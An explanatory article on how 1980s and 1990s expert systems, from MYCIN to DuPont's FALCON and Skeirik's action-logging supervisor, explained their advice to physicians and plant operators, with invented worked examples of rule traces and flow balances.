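# Explanation facilities of 1980s and 1990s expert systems for process control

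## How an expert system worked and explained itself

An expert system, also called a knowledge-based system, is a computer program that applies human knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to the facts of a particular case. In the 1980s and 1990s, oil refineries and chemical plants installed expert systems that read live measurements from the plant and advised the operators in the control room. Many of these programs had an explanation facility, which told the user why the system asked a question, reached a conclusion or recommended an action. The model for it was MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford that could answer a doctor who typed WHY. The subject is of some interest today because plants have begun to try controllers that learn from data and have no rules to display.

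### The control room

Most adjustments in a refinery or chemical plant are automatic. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels, and the important measurements feed control loops. NIST's *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines a loop as consisting of sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves and motors, and the signals that pass between them. The controller compares each measurement with a setpoint, the value the operators want, and moves the actuator to reduce the difference. The process responds, the sensor reports a new value, and the cycle repeats. For example, a loop that holds the liquid level in a vessel at 50 percent opens the outlet valve a little when the level reads 53 percent and closes it a little when the level reads 47 percent.

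A large plant has hundreds of such loops. Operators run them through a distributed control system, in which small networked computers near the equipment control the loops. Its consoles, in a central room, show the measurements and sound an alarm when one crosses a limit that the engineers have set.

The operators change setpoints, start and stop equipment, send colleagues out to look at pumps and valves, and deal with whatever the control loops cannot handle alone. Their work is hardest during an upset, when one fault disturbs many measurements and sets off many alarms. Each alarm identifies a measurement and a limit, but not the cause. Tracing the alarms back to the fault takes experience, which the plant loses when operators retire. Plant managers saw a use for expert systems here. Most of the programs they bought were advisory systems, which recommend actions and leave the operator to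 take them, whereas a closed-loop system changes valves or setpoints itself. The difference matters for explanation because an operator who acts on advice is responsible for the result.

### Rules, facts and inference

A rule-based expert system has a set of rules, a store of facts about the current case, and an inference engine, the general-purpose program that applies the rules to the facts. Each rule has conditions and a conclusion. When the facts satisfy all of a rule's conditions, the rule "fires" and the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the store of facts, where it may satisfy the conditions of other rules. Knowledge specific to the subject is kept in the rules rather than the engine, so an engineer can in principle add a rule about pumps without changing the engine's code.

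An engine can work through the rules in either direction. In backward chaining, which MYCIN used, the engine starts from a question, such as which organism is causing an infection, finds the rules whose conclusions would answer it, and checks their conditions. Each unsettled condition becomes a new question, handled the same way, until the engine reaches something that only the user can supply. In forward chaining, the engine starts from incoming data, applies every rule whose conditions the data satisfy, and continues until no new conclusions follow. Programs that monitor a plant mostly have to chain forward, since the data arrive whether or not anyone has asked a question.

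### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN advised physicians on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Its explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule MYCIN was considering in the programming language LISP. The research group noticed that showing the rule in English would partly justify the on-screen question to a physician, so they built a translator. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY, extended it to let users follow the whole chain of reasoning, and added its counterpart, HOW.

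The translator was feasible because the rules varied so little. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reports that every MYCIN rule was built from a library of 60 primitive functions, each of which had an English template with blanks. A new rule therefore needed no new explanatory text. One rule, in translation, is that if the gram stain of an organism is negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how firmly the conclusion would hold if the conditions were definitely true.

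As it reasoned, MYCIN kept a record that its designers called the history tree. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, and how the program had pursued it, either by asking the user or by trying certain rules. For each rule, the tree showed whether it had succeeded and, if not, why. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up the tree from the current question toward the goals above it, and HOW by moving down from a conclusion to whatever supported it.

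Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program first displays its interpretation of the question, since "why" alone can mean several things, and then explains that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists three conditions of Rule 037 that are already established (a negative gram stain, a rod shape, and an organism that can live with or without oxygen) and the one still open, that the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital. If that condition also holds, the organism probably belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8.

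When the physician types WHY again, the program moves up one level in its reasoning tree and explains that it needs the category to identify the organism, using Rule 003. The physician then asks HOW the program knew about the oxygen, and it cites Rule 027, which had assigned 0.8 to an organism that tolerates both conditions and 0.2 to one that avoids oxygen. A last HOW, about the gram stain, reaches the bottom of the tree, where no rule is involved because the physician had supplied that fact at question 11.

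After a consultation, the user could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a certain decision. MYCIN then looked for the rules that would have led to that decision and reported what had prevented them from applying.

All of these answers are rule traces, explanations that list the rules that fired and the facts that satisfied them. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, Southwick (1991) found that traces were still widely used fifteen years later, especially in expert-system shells, commercial packages that supply an engine and an empty rule base for the buyer to fill. A shell's vendor cannot know whether the buyer will write rules about cracking furnaces or mortgage applications, and a trace is the only kind of explanation that works for both.

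### A rule trace from a distillation column

An invented example shows what a trace looks like in a plant. A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through a stack of perforated trays while liquid runs down over them, and a steam-heated boiler at the base, the reboiler, keeps the vapour coming. At 14:32 the instruments give these values:

| Measurement | Normal | 14:32 |
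|---|---|---|
| Pressure difference across the column | 0.18 bar | 0.31 bar |
| Pressure at the base | 1.50 bar | 1.62 bar |
| Pressure at the top | 1.32 bar | 1.32 bar |
| Liquid level in the base | 52% | 38%, from 52% ten minutes earlier |
| Steam flow to the reboiler | 8.2 t/h | 9.4 t/h |
| Feed flow | 42.0 t/h | 42.0 t/h, steady for 30 minutes |

The rule base contains four rules:

```
RULE 1  IF   the pressure-difference reading agrees, within
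             0.02 bar, with base pressure minus top pressure
        THEN the pressure-difference reading is reliable

RULE 2  IF   the pressure-difference reading is reliable
        AND  the pressure difference is above 0.25 bar
        AND  the base level has fallen more than 10 points
             in 10 minutes
        THEN the column is flooding

RULE 3  IF   the column is flooding
        AND  the feed flow is steady
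        AND  the steam flow is more than 10% above normal
        THEN the cause is too much steam

RULE 4  IF   the cause is too much steam
        THEN advise a 5% cut in steam flow
```

A forward-chaining engine takes the readings and fires Rule 1, whose conclusion completes the conditions of Rule 2, and so on down to the advice. A backward-chaining engine could use the same rules to answer the question "is the column flooding?" It would begin at Rule 2, find that it needed to know whether the reading was reliable, go to Rule 1, and stop once Rule 2 had given an answer. If the operator asked how the forward-chaining program had arrived at its advice, the trace would run backward from the result:

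```
14:32  ADVICE: cut reboiler steam from 9.4 to 8.9 t/h

RULE 4 fired because
   the cause is too much steam                 [RULE 3]
RULE 3 fired because
   the column is flooding                      [RULE 2]
   the feed flow is steady                     [42.0 t/h]
   steam flow is more than 10% above normal    [9.4; normal 8.2]
RULE 2 fired because
   the pressure-difference reading is reliable [RULE 1]
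   the pressure difference is above 0.25 bar   [0.31 bar]
   the base level has fallen more than
   10 points in 10 minutes                     [52% to 38%]
RULE 1 fired because
   the reading agrees with base minus top      [0.31; 1.62 - 1.32 = 0.30]
```

An operator who knows that somebody recalibrated the level gauge at 14:25 can see at once from the explanation that the advice depends on that gauge, and can discard the advice. An engineer who thinks 0.25 bar is too low a limit can see which rule to change.

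### Why designers expected explanation to win acceptance

The MYCIN group assumed that explanation was valuable before they had evidence for it. A 1973 essay by G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked at MIT on a program for diagnosing kidney failure, had impressed them by arguing that experts would use and improve a program only if it could give reasons in terms they understood. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter by the group, recalls that the point seemed "immediately intuitive". It lists five overlapping purposes of explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Its argument about persuasion applies equally in the control room. Physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do on a program's recommendation, so they have to understand the basis for that recommendation well enough to accept the responsibility.

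In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) also argued for explanations on safety grounds. Expert systems cover a narrow field and rely on rules of thumb that fail in unusual cases. An explanation can help a user notice that a case lies outside the program's competence.

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a questionnaire in which 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions rated highest, at 1.42, followed by portability at 1.14. The requirements that the program never err in planning treatment (−0.25) and never make a wrong diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom. These physicians would apparently accept a program that made mistakes as long as they could inspect its reasoning.

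The sample was friendlier to computers than the profession at large. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41 percent who replied out of 149 physicians on the Stanford faculty or affiliated with it. The tutorial group was more optimistic about how computers would affect medicine, but Teach and Shortliffe found no such differences between subgroups on the requirements. The tutorial group's optimism therefore probably does not explain how the requirements ranked. A larger doubt is that the survey recorded what physicians said they would want from programs that few of them had used. Finding out whether an explanation changes what people do with advice requires experiments, which researchers ran later, some of them with process operators.

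### What a trace leaves out

Swartout's own work began with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. The program could translate its own code into English and trace what it had done for a given patient, but it disappointed its users. In informal trials in the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and voice their questions as they arose. He answered the questions himself and taped the sessions, but did no statistical analysis. The program could have answered the questions about method, such as how it calculated a target. Users also asked for reasons, and one wanted to know why the dose should be reduced temporarily. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, an answer the program could not have given.

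The program could not explain why it took a step because its code did not contain the reason. When a patient's blood calcium was high, it multiplied the dose by 0.75, and its trace accurately reported the multiplication. The programmer knew when he wrote this step that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms under digitalis, but the program could carry out the step without that fact. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The trace also reported too much, giving bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, the same prominence as medical ones.

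A rule's justification is the reason it is sound. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found the same gap when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and the explanation facility helped them surprisingly little. His example is a rule that forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and teeth and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN applied the rule and could print it, but had no record linking it to bones or teeth.

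The trace in the distillation example also omits the physical cause. It shows that the program connects a high pressure difference and a falling level with flooding, and flooding with steam, but not why. Vapour that rises too fast holds the liquid up on the trays. The liquid piles up there, which raises the pressure difference, and less of it reaches the base, so the level drops. Cutting the steam slows the vapour and lets the liquid drain. An operator who does not have this in mind may well reject the advice, because a flooded column also separates badly, and the ordinary remedy for poor separation is more steam. The operator cannot tell from the four rules which remedy is right.

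Some rules need less support. Clancey sorted the justifications of MYCIN's rules by type and observed that when a rule rests on a definition or a plain fact about the world, it is enough to say so. Rule 1 is like that, since the pressure difference across a column is by definition base pressure minus top pressure. Causal rules such as Rule 2 are harder, and he saw no natural place to stop explaining them. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can continue into the chemistry of bonding, and an explanation of flooding can continue into fluid mechanics. How far to go depends on what the listener already knows.

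Clancey identified a second omission, the strategy behind the order in which a program does things. One of MYCIN's rules lists as its first condition that the infection is meningitis and as its third that it is bacterial. The rule's writer chose that order to settle the general question before the particular one, but the rule does not record this reason, so MYCIN could not explain it. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a successor program, NEOMYCIN, which could explain its strategy because it had a separate set of rules for it. When a user asked why it was asking about a recent stay in hospital, NEOMYCIN replied that it was rounding out the diagnosis by looking generally into the patient's medical history, whereas MYCIN would have recited a rule. Sometimes MYCIN's order had no reason behind it. The program tried the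 rules for a goal in numerical order, so one question could come before another simply because somebody had typed in its rule earlier.

In the distillation rules, two conditions carry the diagnostic strategy. Rule 1 reflects engineers' practice of questioning an instrument before diagnosing the process. Without it, a drifting transmitter could set off a nuisance announcement, which is a warning or piece of advice caused by noise, sensor error or an irrelevant condition. Similarly, Rule 3 requires steady feed because a surge in feed can also flood a column, and that cause must be excluded before the flooding is attributed to excess steam. An experienced operator will recognise both precautions, but a newcomer sees a trace of eight conditions that appear equally important, although only the excess steam is something to correct.

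One easy remedy was canned text, sentences that the programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the program. An engineer could attach the paragraph about vapour and liquid to Rule 2 in ten minutes. Swartout objected that the text and the rule can then become inconsistent. If a colleague later raises the limit from 0.25 to 0.28 bar and forgets to update the paragraph, the explanation will describe something the program no longer does. A trace avoids this problem because it consists of the rules themselves. Canned text also requires the programmer to foresee every question. Swartout's own solution, XPLAIN, generated the advisory program automatically from a model of the medical facts and recorded the derivation, from which it could produce justifications. Designers of some process systems later tried to produce justifications from models of the plant.

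Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a reason so slowly that they had plainly not been using it. The steps between symptom and conclusion stay the same from case to case, so an expert stops thinking about them, and leaving them out of the rules was not carelessness. He also doubted that rewriting the rules around causes would help, because many of the intermediate steps cannot be observed and a program that tried to confirm each one would diagnose badly. A control-room program faces the same difficulty, since no instrument measures how much liquid is on the seventeenth tray. On this view, a rule that works well and the explanation that makes it understandable are different pieces of knowledge, and somebody has to write down both.

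Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) thought that the distinctions had held up but that he had been wrong to regard a justification as an objective proof that a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with the previous version of the model in use. That description suits a plant rather well, because if an operator asks why the limit is 0.25 bar, the answer is likely to be that the old limit gave the warning too late in an incident some years ago. Clancey also thought he had neglected how people settle on an explanation together by going back and forth, though there is less opportunity for that in a control room than in a clinic.

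### Reasoning in real time

A physician using MYCIN sat at a terminal and answered the program's questions about a patient. The facts of the case did not change during the consultation, and neither the physician nor the program had a time limit. Most of these conditions no longer held when engineers connected expert systems to process plants.

*Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, a 1988 article in *AI Magazine* by Laffey and colleagues, surveyed the early attempts and described what such a program must handle. Its data become invalid as time passes or as events change the state of the plant. It runs continuously instead of stopping at a final answer. It takes its input from sensors, some of which will be faulty or silent, and must interrupt its work when something more urgent happens. It has to reason about past, present and future, since a steady level of 38 percent means something different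 from a level that has fallen to 38 from 52 in ten minutes. It has to work alongside conventional control software. It must also meet deadlines, because correct advice is useless if it arrives after the column has tripped. The shells then on the market were designed for consultations and met few of these demands.

Two other papers describe the mismatch. *Time-constrained reasoning and consistency maintenance for real-time knowledge-based systems* notes that many programs described as real-time took input directly from plant sensors but had few features for time-critical work or a changing environment. Le and Homeier, in *Portable Inference Engine*, examined CLIPS, a widely used forward-chaining tool. CLIPS gains its speed from Rete, an algorithm that remembers which conditions the current facts satisfy and recomputes only what has changed. The time saved depends on most facts staying the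 same from one cycle to the next, which may not happen with a stream of live measurements. Le and Homeier also objected that CLIPS chose among competing rules by a policy fixed in advance, which might not put the most urgent problem first.

In the distillation example, suppose the operator cuts the steam at 14:34 and the pressure difference has fallen to 0.22 bar by 14:41. Rule 2 no longer holds, so the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the column is flooding, then the conclusion about steam that rested on it, and then the advice. To do this, it needs a record of which conclusions depend on which. It would use the same record to answer HOW, so a plant system that can retract its conclusions cleanly has most of what it needs for a trace.

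The WHY command is less useful. In MYCIN it meant "why do you want to know this?", and users had reason to ask only because the program kept requesting information. Scott and colleagues had already observed that a program that does not consult its user during a run cannot explain itself during that run unless it can be interrupted, and that its user can question only the final state. A forward-chaining program that reads its data from the distributed control system requests little or no information from the operator. The operator wants to know how the program reached its advice and, during an upset, why it is recommending something about the steam when six other alarms are sounding. A trace does not answer the second question, which is about strategy.

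During a process upset, the operator may not ask for an explanation at all. Typing a command and reading a dozen lines takes perhaps a minute when time is shortest, and an upset leaves no time to ask WHY repeatedly, as the physician does. A designer can put a short reason in the message itself, but somebody must then decide in advance which of the eight conditions the operator needs to see. Alternatively, the program can save the full trace for the shift supervisor to read at a quieter time or for the engineer to read the next morning.

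A saved trace must include the data behind it. Southwick describes Joe, a 1989 program by Wick and Slagle that stamped every value with its time so that it could answer questions about *when* as well as how. Time stamps were a refinement in a hospital consultation, but they are closer to a necessity in a plant. If the supervisor asks at 15:00 why the program recommended less steam at 14:32, and the program checks the current readings instead of the earlier ones, it will find no flooding in the column and therefore no reason for its advice.

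## FALCON and its successors at DuPont

FALCON was the first expert system that DuPont ran on live data from a plant. It diagnosed faults in the production of adipic acid, one of the two main ingredients of nylon 6,6, at a nylon plant in Victoria, Texas. DuPont developed it in the mid-1980s as a demonstration project with the Foxboro Company, a maker of control equipment, and the University of Delaware. In its first months at the plant, FALCON detected most of the faults it was designed to detect, but it also gave false alarms. By 1991 it was no longer in use. DuPont followed it with a quality-control system at the same plant and, separately, supervisory software that logged its own actions.

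### Building FALCON

Plants make adipic acid by oxidising an organic feed with nitric acid, which gives off heat and gas. Stanley (1991), in *Experiences Using Knowledge-Based Reasoning in Online Control Systems*, writes that the faults that mattered included failed pumps, fouled heat exchangers, restricted off-gas flow and broken components in the control system itself. FALCON had about 650 rules, written in custom LISP code, and chained forward from 31 measured variables. Stanley worked for Gensym, which sold the software that DuPont adopted afterwards, so his verdict on FALCON may be biased, but his figures are close to other writers'. Skeirik, in *Process control system with action logging*, a patent that DuPont applied for in September 1987, gives up to 30 measurements and up to 25 faults, and says the work took several man-years. Hutton, Ponton and Waters (1990), in *AI applications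 in process design, operation and safety*, count 600 rules relating about 200 concepts. They also place the plant in Delaware, probably because they confused its location with the university's.

The developers built a detailed dynamic simulation of the process to test FALCON, because they could not break pumps in a working plant and waiting for pumps to fail would have taken years. They introduced faults into the simulation and checked whether FALCON identified them. The simulation covered at least 25 likely faults. FALCON succeeded only when one fault occurred at a time.

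Its knowledge combined physical equations for the flow of material and heat with what engineers knew about this particular plant and how its measurements had behaved in the past. Stanley considered the combination essential because the equations provided a second estimate of quantities that were also measured at the plant. A program needs this second estimate to distinguish a faulty reading from a fault in the process.

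### How a balance points to a faulty sensor

The principle is that whatever flows into a vessel must flow out again, unless it accumulates there. The following example is invented and much simpler than the adipic acid process. Liquid flows through vessel A into vessel B and leaves B by two pipes. Both liquid levels are steady, so nothing is accumulating. The four flow meters give these readings:

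| Meter | Position | Normal (t/h) | Reading (t/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | into A | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| F2 | from A to B | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| F3 | out of B, product | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| F4 | out of B, purge | 2.0 | 2.1 |

An ordinary alarm would report that F2 is low, which could mean a blockage, a leak, a failing pump or a bad meter. A program can narrow this down by working out three balances:

```
Around A:      F1 - F2       =  20.1 - 17.9        =  +2.2
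Around B:      F2 - F3 - F4  =  17.9 - 18.0 - 2.1  =  -2.2
Around both:   F1 - F3 - F4  =  20.1 - 18.0 - 2.1  =   0.0
```

If normal noise accounts for differences of up to 0.5 t/h, the first two balances fail and the third, which leaves out F2, closes. Both failing balances use F2, and they fail by the same amount in opposite directions. The liquid is evidently flowing through as usual, and the F2 meter is reading about 2.2 t/h too low.

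Other faults produce other patterns, though not always distinct ones:

| Fault | Around A | Around B | Around both |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 meter reads 2.2 low | +2.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Vessel A leaks 2.2 t/h | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| F1 meter reads 2.2 high | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |

A leak from A and a high reading on F1 look identical in the balances. To tell them apart, the program needs plant-specific rules that draw on other information, such as the position of the feed valve, the recent history of F1, or an engineer's knowledge that this meter has given trouble before.

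The example also suggests why FALCON could handle only single faults. Suppose F1 and F2 both read 2.2 t/h low. The balance around A closes because the two errors cancel, and the other two balances fail by −2.2 t/h. F3 reading 2.2 t/h high would produce the same pattern, so a program that assumes one fault at a time will conclude that F3 is faulty when it is working correctly. An operator who receives only the conclusion cannot detect the mistake, but might if they could also see the three balances and knew that an electrician had been working on both upstream meters.

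During start-up, more flows into the vessels than out while they fill, so the balances fail even though nothing is broken. Stanley reports that diagnosis was hard during start-up and other periods of rapid change. The developers worked hard to make FALCON recognise when the plant had shut down or its safety interlocks had taken over, so that it would not produce a stream of advice about a process that was not running.

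### What the operators were told

*Some lessons learned using expert systems for process control* (Shirley, 1987) describes Foxboro's experience with expert systems on two processes, a heat exchanger and an adipic acid reactor. The reactor system is almost certainly FALCON. When a problem occurred, the program alerted the operator to the problem and its probable cause.

A probable cause is already an explanation of a kind. It accounts for what the instruments are showing, and it is what an operator facing a screen of alarms most needs. MYCIN's HOW command supplied something else, an account of how the program had reached its conclusion. In the flow example the two would look like this:

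```
Diagnosis:   Flow meter F2 has failed and is reading low.

Reasoning:   The balances around A and around B fail by 2.2 t/h
             in opposite directions. The balance around both
             vessels, which does not use F2, closes.
```

FALCON's operators probably could not ask it to explain its reasoning. Neither Shirley's summary nor Stanley's much longer account mentions a command for doing so. The developers could have built one, since a forward-chaining program with explicit rules can keep a trace, but they may have seen little need for it. Operators who learn that a particular pump has probably failed can send somebody to check it, which settles the matter faster than reading rules. An explanation would be more useful when the diagnosis is a faulty sensor, because a bad meter often looks the same as a good one and the only evidence of the fault is arithmetic that the operator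 has not seen.

Hutton and colleagues also report that FALCON's developers acknowledged the program could not give a partial diagnosis of a fault they had not anticipated. This is slightly surprising because FALCON used balances, and a burst pipe upsets a material balance whether or not anybody has written a rule about burst pipes. Stanley counts this as a general advantage of the method, because a program can at least warn that something is wrong in a certain part of the plant. However, Hutton and colleagues describe FALCON's knowledge as shallow and drawn from experience. The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that the program calculated the balances from physics but used rules to connect specific patterns of imbalance with named faults. A pattern that matched no rule would then have produced no message, even though the program had calculated the imbalance.

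### Results in the plant

During the first months of operation, six faults of the types that FALCON covered occurred, and it detected five. That is encouraging but rests on very few cases. A program that caught only half of such faults in the long run would still catch at least five out of six about one time in nine. The count also excludes faults outside the defined types. Stanley does not say how many nuisance announcements FALCON made over the same period. An operator deciding whether to believe a message would want to know that more than the detection rate, because if a program makes five correct announcements and five false ones, each message has only an even chance of being correct.

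The nuisance announcements came from noise, sensor errors and passing conditions in the process. The developers first tried announcing a fault only after the program had detected it repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that the program checks a balance once a minute and noise alone pushes it over the limit in one check out of a hundred. The operators will then get about 14 false announcements a day. If the program waits for three failures in a row, and the noise in each minute is independent of the last, the rate drops to one in roughly two years, but announcements of real faults are delayed by two minutes. Real noise tends to persist from one minute to the next, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

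The second remedy was to smooth the sensor readings with filters. FALCON's rules used both raw and filtered values, because smoothing also delays the response to a real change.

Thermocouples, which measure temperature, caused a more stubborn problem because their readings drift slowly and waiting does not remove the error. This drift can have a large effect on an energy balance. In a cooler where 100 tonnes of water an hour warms from 25 °C to 35 °C, the water removes about 1.16 megawatts. If the outlet thermocouple drifts upward by one degree over several months, the calculated figure rises to 1.28 megawatts. A program that limits the discrepancy to 0.10 megawatts would then report a fault.

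The developers corrected for this by periodically calculating a bias, the smoothed value of the recent imbalance, and subtracting it from each new result. In the cooler example, the bias would settle near 0.12, leaving a corrected imbalance close to zero, and a sudden fault would still stand out. The method would miss a genuine loss of heat that grew as slowly as the drift, because the bias would cancel it too.

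Stanley writes that tuning the filters and delays required engineering judgement. They had to be strong enough to prevent nuisance announcements but still leave operators time to act before a fault became dangerous. Monsanto's engineers had the same problem with noise at their Krummrich chemical plant and likewise delayed messages until the program had reached the same conclusion several times.

These corrections make the program more believable but its reasoning harder to explain. An operator could in principle have checked the earlier program's diagnoses against the numbers on the console, but the corrected program's conclusions might depend on a smoothed flow, a temperature balance with a correction the program had worked out itself, and a count of earlier detections, none of which the console showed. An accurate trace would have to include them, and a reader would need to know why they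 were there.

### Why DuPont dropped it

The operators do not seem to have forced DuPont to abandon FALCON. Stanley describes DuPont as encouraged by the project's technical success, and the company went on to build other online systems. It built them in G2, a commercial package for real-time expert systems, because custom LISP code cost too much to write and maintain.

Plants change constantly. If engineers add a bypass around vessel B in the flow example, two of the three balances become wrong, along with every rule that uses them, and the program will report faults until somebody corrects it. FALCON had hundreds of rules about specific equipment, and changing them required a LISP programmer. Stanley's employer profited from this conclusion, but others reached it too. Four years earlier, Skeirik, who worked at DuPont and was also promoting an alternative, had observed that the choice of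 LISP made the knowledge base hard to maintain through process changes. Hutton and colleagues, who were not promoting an alternative, list as FALCON's first weakness that its knowledge was specific to one process, which made it difficult to maintain or to use on another plant, even one of the same type.

A readable trace might have helped more with maintaining the rules than in the control room. Engineers who alter a pipe need to find the rules that depended on it, and a record of which measurements support which conclusions would show them where to look. They would still have needed to know LISP to edit the rules.

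### The quality-control system of 1990

In March 1990 DuPont started a new expert system, built in G2, at the same nylon plant. It was meant to keep product quality steady, with special emphasis on purer adipic acid, less waste and the same response from every shift. It balanced flows and inventories between parts of the process and controlled the composition of streams.

When something needed attention, the display automatically showed the operator a response plan, whose steps Stanley calls easy to follow. Unlike FALCON's diagnoses, which left operators to decide what to do, the plan listed the actions to take. Stanley does not say whether the plans at Victoria also gave reasons for the steps. He reports that the system helped operators understand the complex behaviour of the process and made their actions more uniform. The uniformity is easy to believe, since all the operators were reading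 the same plans. The claim about understanding rests on a software supplier's account of DuPont's experience, with no test of what the operators had learned.

One argument for the system was that experts were scarce. Stanley puts an expert's normal availability in a plant that runs around the clock at about 15 percent, or some 25 hours a week. At night the operator has the plan but nobody to ask about it, so the missing reasons matter more then than during the day, when an engineer who knows them is nearby.

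#### Rejecting the advice

In the successful applications that Stanley surveyed, the operator could always override the program, even where it acted on the plant directly. In DuPont's systems, an operator who rejected advice could also type a comment explaining why. A local engineer reviewed the comments from time to time and updated the knowledge base where necessary. Stanley attributes this feature to DuPont's applications in general, not to the Victoria plant in particular.

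In MYCIN the program answered the physician's questions, but with the comment box the operator gave the explanation, and the people who maintained the program read it. In the distillation example in the previous section, an operator discarded advice to cut the steam because somebody had just recalibrated the level gauge. If the operator only ignores the message, the engineer never hears of it, and the program will give the same advice after the next recalibration. A six-word comment is enough for the engineer to add a rule that suspends the advice for ten minutes after work on the gauge. Over several years, such comments would also form what Clancey later called a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with earlier versions.

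The facility depended on operators taking the time to write comments, probably at busy moments, and on an engineer reading them. The faulty rule stayed in use between reviews. Stanley does not report how many comments DuPont received or how many led to changes, but he says that in general operators indirectly helped improve the expert systems and used them as a tutor.

Traces could make operators' comments more useful, though he does not make this connection. An operator who sees that the advice depends on the level gauge can write that the gauge is unreliable. That helps the engineer much more than "wrong" or "not now", which an operator might write after seeing only the advice.

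#### Ranked faults

DuPont's experience also showed that users wanted the program to rank the possible faults or attach some measure of probability to each. In the flow example, a leak and a faulty meter produce identical imbalances, so a program that names only one of them hides real uncertainty. From a list that puts the meter first and the leak second, an operator can see what to check and what to worry about in the meantime. MYCIN had offered certainty factors a decade earlier. Such rankings or numbers add information that a rule trace lacks, because a trace shows only the case for the program's conclusion and not how likely the next candidate is.

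Richard Fickelscherer and Daniel Chester, who had both worked on FALCON, later built this into a commercial program called FALCONEER, which was not a DuPont system. The chemical company FMC began using it in 2001 on an electrolytic process (Lenz, Fickelscherer and Chester, 2004, *Solutions for Information Overload from Process Control Systems*). Engineers supply equations that hold when the plant is running normally. The program continuously checks which equations no longer hold, as in the flow example, and gives every possible fault a certainty between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that at least some of the evidence does not support the fault, and a value of 1 means that the fault is a highly plausible explanation of the plant's behavior. The program alerts operators when a certainty passes a chosen threshold.

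FALCONEER also addressed several of the complaints about FALCON. It could diagnose more than one fault at once, it stayed idle until start-up was complete, and nobody had to write its rules by hand. At FMC, engineers provided 24 material and energy balances and three performance equations, covering about 100 sensors. The program used these to derive some 250 possible faults and 60,000 diagnostic rules. Swartout's XPLAIN had also generated its program from a model. If the plant changes, an engineer can correct the balance and generate the rules again. Sixty thousand rules are too many for anyone to read, so an explanation of a FALCONEER alert would have to refer to the balances. Lenz and colleagues were selling the software, and their account concentrates on what it detected.

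### Skeirik's action log

FALCON gave advice but made no changes to the plant. Richard Skeirik worked at DuPont on programs that make changes themselves, and he approached explanation differently, by restricting what the program was allowed to do. His action-logging patent is one of a group that DuPont filed together in September 1987, which also includes *Process control system with reconfigurable expert rules and control modules*.

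The patents describe a supervisory program that adjusts the setpoints of the ordinary control loops to keep the product within specification. Skeirik objected that existing programs of this kind adjusted setpoints continuously. An operator watching a setpoint creep up and down all day cannot tell which movements matter or whether the program is working well.

His remedy was to let the supervisor act only in separate, significant steps. One way to do this is with a deadband, a range within which the program ignores changes. In the table's example, a supervisor must supply a column with 0.2 tonnes of steam per tonne of feed. The table compares adjusting the steam continuously with waiting until the feed has moved by more than 1.0 t/h since the last action. The figures are invented, but the 15-minute cycle is one that Skeirik suggests.

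| Time | Feed (t/h) | Steam, continuous (t/h) | Steam, with deadband (t/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 40.0 | 8.00 | 8.0 |
| 08:15 | 40.4 | 8.08 | 8.0 |
| 08:30 | 40.2 | 8.04 | 8.0 |
| 08:45 | 40.9 | 8.18 | 8.0 |
| 09:00 | 41.5 | 8.30 | 8.3 |
| 09:15 | 41.3 | 8.26 | 8.3 |

The continuous supervisor makes five changes in 75 minutes and the other makes one. Skeirik wanted the program to report every such change in something close to ordinary language, with the time, the amount, the place and the reason. The entry for 09:00 might read:

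```
09:00  Reboiler steam raised from 8.0 to 8.3 t/h.
       Reason: feed has risen from 40.0 to 41.5 t/h
       since the last change.
```

The program would keep these messages in a cumulative record for operators and support staff to review. Skeirik pointed out that the effects of a change made for the sake of quality can outlast a shift, so the people dealing with them may not have been on duty when it was made. He also wanted the program to report when it would have acted but could not, for instance because a valve was already at its limit. An operator reading such an entry would know that the program could not make the change and that a person may have to step in.

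In feedback control, where the program corrects a measured error, engineers already used deadbands to avoid chasing noise. Skeirik added statistical tests of whether a series of laboratory results has really shifted from its target. These restrictions do little harm to control, because most of the changes they suppress would have been responses to noise. The steam example is feedforward control, in which one variable follows another by a fixed rule, and Skeirik acknowledged that engineers normally did not use a deadband there. At 08:45 the feed has really risen, and the column is getting 0.18 t/h less steam than it should. Skeirik accepted slightly looser control in exchange for a record that people could follow.

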